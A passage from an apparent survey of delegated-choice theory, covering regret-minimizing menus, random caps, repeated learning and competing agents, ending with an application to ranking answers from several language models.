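max_i E[v_i] + E[max_i (v_i − c_i)⁺]

The first term is what the principal gets by choosing the action with the highest mean and inspecting nothing. The second is the first-best for values net of the inspection cost. The principal can secure half of the second term by asking for a proposal, inspecting it and applying a suitable cutoff, as in the case of free checks. The benchmark is therefore at most the utility from the first method plus twice the utility from the second, so the better of the two gives at least a third of the benchmark, by the same arithmetic as for threshold menus.

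The factor of 3 is essentially tight, and improves to 2 if all inspections cost the same. Both methods are necessary, because asking for a proposal and inspecting it is useless when inspections are very expensive, and choosing without the agent does badly in the example with 100 machines and cheap inspections.

If consulting the agent costs money, the principal must also decide whether to consult. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that constant-factor rules exist when the fee is high or low, which leaves intermediate fees without a general guarantee. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when the fee is too high to be worth paying, because deciding which actions to inspect is already NP-hard without an agent.

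## Unknown distributions: worst-case regret and learning

Nearly all the rules so far depend on probabilities. To set a cutoff at half the first-best, for example, the principal needs a rough estimate of the first-best. A firm entering a new market may have no basis for one.

Without knowing the distribution, the principal loses the one-half guarantee. Suppose project X is worth 1 to the principal and project Y is worth 1,000, and the agent prefers X. If the principal accepts X, the agent proposes it even when Y is available, and the principal gets 1 out of a possible 1,000. If the principal rejects X, it gets nothing when X is the only project. The principal can't avoid both risks, and without probabilities it can't judge which one to take. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so no deterministic rule can secure a fixed share of the first-best from one agent in one round.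 Hajiaghayi and Shin make the same point about rules that use no prior.

Accepting X with some probability p doesn't help if Y gives the agent almost nothing. When X is the only project, the principal gets a share p of the first-best, so p must be at least the share it wants to guarantee. But the agent then prefers a chance p of X to getting Y for certain.

Regret is a more useful measure here if values have a known upper limit, because a state with little at stake can cause only a little regret.

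### Regret in project choice

Guo and Shmaya scale both parties' payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and let the agent have any finite set of projects. If the principal accepts exactly the projects worth at least 1/2 to it, its regret is never more than 1/2. No deterministic rule guarantees lower regret. Consider a project worth 1/2 to the principal and 1 to the agent. Accepting it leads to regret of 1/2 if the agent is hiding a project worth 1 to the principal, and rejecting it leads to the same regret if the agent has no other project.

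Random approval lowers this figure if the agent gains something from every project. Suppose the agent's payoff u is always at least 0.5. The best rule for single proposals always approves projects worth at least 2/3 to the principal, and approves any other project with probability 0.5/u. The agent then expects exactly 0.5 from proposing any project below the cutoff, so it has no reason to prefer such a project to one above the cutoff. If all its projects are below the cutoff, it is willing to propose the one that is best for the principal. The principal's regret is at most 1/3.

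The principal does even better if the agent can propose several projects and the principal draws one at random. If the agent proposes only the earlier project worth 1/2, the principal approves it half the time. If the agent also lists a project worth 1 to the principal and nothing to itself, the principal chooses each with probability 1/2. The agent's favourite is equally likely to be chosen either way, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the other project. The principal's regret is 1/4 in both cases.

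| Rule | Worst-case regret, agent's payoffs from 0 to 1 | Worst-case regret, agent's payoffs from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random approval of one proposal | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Random choice among several proposals | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Two proposals are enough to reach the lowest figures, one for the project the agent wants to push and one for the principal's favourite.

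A lottery over several proposals can also guarantee the principal a fixed share of the first-best. Let u be the agent's highest payoff from any project on its list, and w its payoff from the listed project that the principal likes best. The principal takes its own favourite with probability 1/2, the agent's favourite with probability (u − w)/(2u), and otherwise nothing. The agent's expected payoff is w/2 + (u − w)/2 = u/2, whatever else is on the list, so it has no reason to leave anything out. If it lists everything, the principal gets at least half of the first-best in every state, even when values are correlated. But the principal must be able to verify the agent's payoffs as well as its own, and must commit to taking nothing when the lottery requires it. A tiny bonus for longer lists, which Guo and Shmaya suggest for their own rule, would give the agent a positive reason to list everything.

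### Fixed menus when the action is a number

In many decisions the principal can't check anything and can only limit a number, such as the size of an investment. He and colleagues study this case in the standard model with squared losses, where the principal wants the action a to equal a state θ between 0 and 1, and the agent, whose bias is b, wants it to equal θ + b. The principal knows b, which is also between 0 and 1, but not the probability of any state. Its regret is its loss, (a − θ)².

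Every fixed menu has a worst-case regret of at least b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. If the agent takes the same action x in every state, the regret is x² in state 0 and (1 − x)² in state 1, and one of these is at least 1/4. If the agent's action varies with the state, there are two cases. When the menu contains an action x from b to 1 + b, the agent takes it in state x − b, where it is the agent's ideal action. It is too high for the principal by b, so the regret is b². When the menu contains no such action, the agent must sometimes take one above 1 + b, since it would otherwise always take the highest action below b. An action above 1 + b is too high for the principal by more than b in any state, so the regret exceeds b².

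Two simple menus reach this limit. The principal can allow everything from 0 to 1, for a regret of b², or fix the action at 1/2, for a regret of 1/4. Giving the agent partial freedom helped the principal when the states were equally likely, but it doesn't help in the worst case, because a cap still lets the agent choose its preferred action in low states.

### Mixing two menus

The principal can lower its worst-case regret by drawing its menu at random. In an example from He and colleagues, b is 1/2, so every fixed menu has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. With probability 1/3, the principal offers only the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3, it lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1.

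| State θ | Regret with {1/4} | Regret with [1/2, 1] | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1667 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The highest average loss is 3/16, or 0.1875, because the first menu does badly only in high states and the second only in low ones. Drawing a menu at random is an improvement only if the principal averages over the draw. Once it has drawn {1/4}, it may lose 0.5625, more than it could lose with either of the best fixed menus.

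### A default, a gap and a random interval

The best random rule has a definite shape. One action, the default a_0, is on every menu. Just above it is a gap of actions that the principal always forbids. Beyond the gap, the principal sometimes allows an interval of higher actions and draws both of its ends at random. He and colleagues prove that the default and the worst-case regret are

a_0 = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)), regret = a_0²

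For b = 1/2, the default is 0.408 and the regret is 0.1665, a third less than with the best fixed menu. No other rule has lower regret, even one where the agent reports the state and the principal then draws the action from a lottery.

| Bias b | Regret of best fixed menu | Regret of best random rule | Forbidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 | 0.285 to 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 | 0.408 to 0.592 |
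| 0.8 | 0.2500 | 0.2386 | 0.488 to 1.112 |

Randomizing helps most when the bias is near 1/2, where full freedom and no freedom are equally bad. With a bias of 0.8, the principal allows actions beyond the gap less than a fifth of the time, and all of them are higher than the principal wants in any state.

The gap keeps the agent at the default in low states. In state 0 the agent's ideal action is b, which is above a_0, so it would leave the default for any action closer to b. Those are the actions between a_0 and 2b − a_0, and the principal has to forbid them all. As the state rises, the agent's ideal action rises too, and eventually it prefers an action above the gap to the default. A firm could run the rule as an approval process, in which it announces the lowest budget for a major expansion and the manager either keeps the routine budget or applies. The firm then uses a lottery to decide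 whether the manager gets to choose from the higher range.

### Why randomness helps

With squared losses, only the average action μ(θ) and its variance τ(θ) in each state matter to the two parties. The principal's regret is (μ(θ) − θ)² + τ(θ). The principal wants the average to rise with the state but stay below the agent's ideal, θ + b. An agent would then like to pass off its state as a slightly higher one, and the principal can discourage this only by making the action more variable in higher states. Where the average changes smoothly, honesty requires

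τ′(θ) = 2(θ + b − μ(θ)) · μ′(θ)

A fixed menu has no variance, so wherever the action changes smoothly with the state, the agent must be getting exactly the action it wants. Variance lowers the principal's utility, but it lets the action respond to the state without reflecting the agent's full bias.

We can derive the default from this condition. Write d(θ) = μ(θ) − θ for the amount by which the average action is too high. The best rule keeps regret constant from state 0 to state 1 − b. If regret were lower somewhere in between, the principal could let the average rise faster there and start from a lower default. Constant regret, together with the honesty condition, gives

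d′(θ) = d(θ)/b − 1

In state 1 − b the agent's ideal action is 1, which is also the principal's ideal in state 1. The two therefore rank lotteries in the same way. If the agent in state 1 − b doesn't want the lottery meant for state 1, the principal in state 1 would also prefer the one meant for 1 − b. So the principal gains nothing by distinguishing between states above 1 − b, and it sets the average action for all of them at the midpoint, 1 − b/2. This makes d(1 − b) equal to b/2. Solving backwards from there gives

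d(θ) = b − (b/2) · e^((θ + b − 1)/b)

and d(0) is the default a_0. Variance is unnecessary in state 0, so the regret there, and the worst-case regret overall, is a_0².

To prove that no rule does better, He and colleagues construct a distribution of states against which every rule loses at least a_0² on average. For b = 1/2, it puts 18% of the probability on state 0 and 30% on state 1, and spreads the rest between 0 and 1/2. In each state θ up to 1/2, the average of all higher states is θ + 1/2, which is the action the agent wants in state θ, so the principal can't gain by shifting the average action up or down over this range.

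Knowing a little about the distribution changes the form of the best rule. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies a principal that knows only the average of the agent's ideal action, and nothing else about its distribution. If this average is higher than the bias, the principal does best to draw a cap at random, show it to the agent and allow every action from 0 up to the cap, with no gap. This rule is strictly better than any fixed cap.

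### When the bias is uncertain or varies

The default-gap-interval rule remains optimal if the principal knows only that the bias is somewhere between 0 and b. Take any menu and any state θ. Let y be the agent's pick if its bias is b, and x its pick if its bias is some smaller β. An agent that wants less never picks a higher action, so x is at most y. The agent with bias β could have taken y but preferred x, so

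(x − θ − β)² ≤ (y − θ − β)²

Expanding the squares gives

(y − θ)² − (x − θ)² ≥ 2β(y − x) ≥ 0

The principal's regret is therefore no higher with the smaller bias, for every menu the principal might draw, so the rule designed for b still guarantees regret of at most a_0². No rule can guarantee less, because the bias might be b. The guarantee holds even if the bias changes from state to state in ways the principal can't predict. But the principal must know the direction of the bias, since the last inequality fails if β is negative.

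*Prior-Free Delegation* considers biases that vary with the state in a known way. If disagreement is small in low states and grows as the state rises, the principal should give the agent what it wants in low states, use variance as before in middle states, and treat all high states alike.

For example, suppose the agent's ideal action is 2θ, so its bias is θ. The best fixed cap is 2/3, with a worst-case regret of 1/9, or 0.111. A random cap reduces this to 0.092. The principal sets the cap at 0.607 half the time and at 1 a quarter of the time, and otherwise draws it from between these values. The cap never binds in states up to 0.303, where the regret is θ² and stays below 0.092.

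The agent's bias can also change sign across states. If the agent overreacts to the state, wanting too little in low states and too much in high ones, the principal lets it choose freely near the point where they agree and restricts it farther away. If the agent underreacts, the principal must randomize even in the state where both want the same action. If that action were available with certainty, the agent would be tempted to choose it in neighbouring states too, where the principal wants a stronger response.

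*Prior-Free Delegation* found that linking several similar decisions doesn't help here, because the states might all be equal, and the principal would then learn nothing from the agent's ranking of them.

### Learning over repeated rounds

A principal that faces the same kind of decision many times can learn what it didn't know at the start. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal that announces in each of T rounds which proposals it will accept. The agent then proposes one project, and the principal observes its value. Regret here means the total shortfall over all rounds compared with the best fixed rule. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

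The simplest case is an agent that considers only the current round and has the same K projects every time. The principal first accepts anything. In each later round, it demands more than the last proposal was worth, until the agent has nothing to offer. The principal then returns to the last value it accepted. If three machines are worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to a firm and the operator prefers the cheaper ones, the firm finds the best machine in the third round and gets nothing in the fourth, which confirms that no better one exists. Its total regret is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.8, however many rounds follow. When K is large, the principal can use a method for finding the highest price a buyer will pay, whose regret grows only as log log T.

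If the values are new in each round, the principal has to learn which cutoff works best on average. Hajiaghayi and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each machine is a possible cutoff, and the recommended grid for 10,000 rounds has only about six. They assume that average utility peaks at a single cutoff and falls away smoothly on both sides. Under this assumption, the regret over T rounds relative to the best cutoff is of order √(T log T). If each round meets the conditions for the one-half guarantee, the principal therefore recovers that guarantee in the long run without knowing any probabilities in advance.

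A patient agent can prevent this. Suppose it has a project worth 1 to the principal and another worth 0.2, and prefers the second. If it always hides the first, the principal can't distinguish it from an agent that has only the second. If the principal accepts the 0.2 project, it loses 0.8 a round when facing the patient agent. If it rejects that project, it gets nothing from an agent that has no other. Either way, regret grows in proportion to T.

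Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore assume that the agent values each round at γ times the one before, with γ below 1. The principal can then delay its response to what it learns, so an agent that hides a project loses utility now and gains only after the delay. With γ = 0.9, the agent values utility 44 rounds away at less than 1% of the same utility now, so hiding a project is rarely worthwhile. The agent must also lose enough by hiding a project, so its utility from every project has to exceed a known minimum y_min. In the table, T_γ stands for 1/(1 − γ).

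| Agent | Values | Order of total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the current round | Same every round | min(K, log log T) |
| Looks only at the current round | New every round | √(T log T) |
| Discounts the future | Same every round | T_γ log(T_γ/y_min) + log T |
| Discounts the future | New every round | √(T log T), plus smaller terms |
| Doesn't discount | Same every round | T |

The result in the fourth row also requires that when two projects differ in value to the principal, their values to the agent differ by a proportionate amount. If y_min is as small as e^(−T), even a discounting agent can force regret of order T.

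The first two rows also apply when the principal deals with a series of different agents, once each, provided their projects come from the same source. A firm with high staff turnover may therefore learn faster than one with a single long-serving operator.

### Competition between agents

A principal that can't wait might consult several agents at once. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) study a model where each of n agents has its own set of projects and proposes one. The principal takes the most valuable proposal, which requires no knowledge of probabilities, and the other agents get nothing.

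Suppose first that the agents can see one another's projects. If the best project of one agent is worth 0.9 and the best of its only rival is worth 0.6, the first agent has to propose something worth at least 0.6 to be sure of winning. The principal therefore gets at least the best project of the second-best agent. If X₁ and X₂ are the values of the best projects of the best and second-best agents, the average shortfall from the first-best is at most

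E[X₁ − X₂]

If the agents are alike and values lie between 0 and 1, E[X₁ − X₂] is at most (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 0.5 for two agents and falls towards 1/e, or 0.37, as n grows. It is much smaller for particular distributions. If each agent has k projects with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is at most about 1.155/k for any number of agents. With ten projects each, the exact value is 0.087 for two agents and 0.011 for ten.

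Competition doesn't help the principal if one agent has all the good projects, because the other agents can't put any pressure on it. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin prove that the shortfall of a principal without a prior can then be almost as large as the whole range of values, no matter which rule the principal uses.

It also matters what the agents know. If they see only their own projects, they may all propose poor ones, because none of them expects strong competition. Even for identical agents with uniform values, the shortfall in the worst equilibrium can be at least

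(k − 1)/(k + 1) − √(log n/(2k + 3))

With two agents and 100 projects each, this is 0.92 out of a possible 1. If the agents' tastes are independent of the principal's values, there is an approximate equilibrium in which the principal gets the first-best. But the approximation is very loose, because even with many agents, each must be willing to pass up a gain of as much as 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

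*Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) finds that the principal's share of the first-best approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, even when agents can't see one another's projects. The principal in this model knows the distributions, so having many agents supplements that knowledge rather than replaces it. The paper also finds that direct competition explains little of the improvement. A likelier explanation is that with many agents, the principal can set a high cutoff and still expect some agent to meet it.

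Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, apply the idea to language models. Several models each generate candidate answers to a question and submit one. Another model, the principal, ranks the submissions. Each submitting model's reward is its rank score multiplied by how often the submitted answer appeared among its own candidates. The designer therefore sets part of the agents' incentives, whereas a firm has to take its operator's tastes as given.

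Zhu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of candidates, the principal does at least as well with several models as with one. They assume the models are alike, that their preferences don't conflict with the principal's, and that no model submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both parties and better for one. In their tests on reasoning benchmarks, their method did better than single models and other ways of combining answers.

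They also prove that each model's regret, measured against the best fixed way of choosing its submissions, grows no faster than √T. This bound doesn't limit the principal's loss. The principal's guarantee is about answers it rates highly, which are correct only as often as its ratings are.
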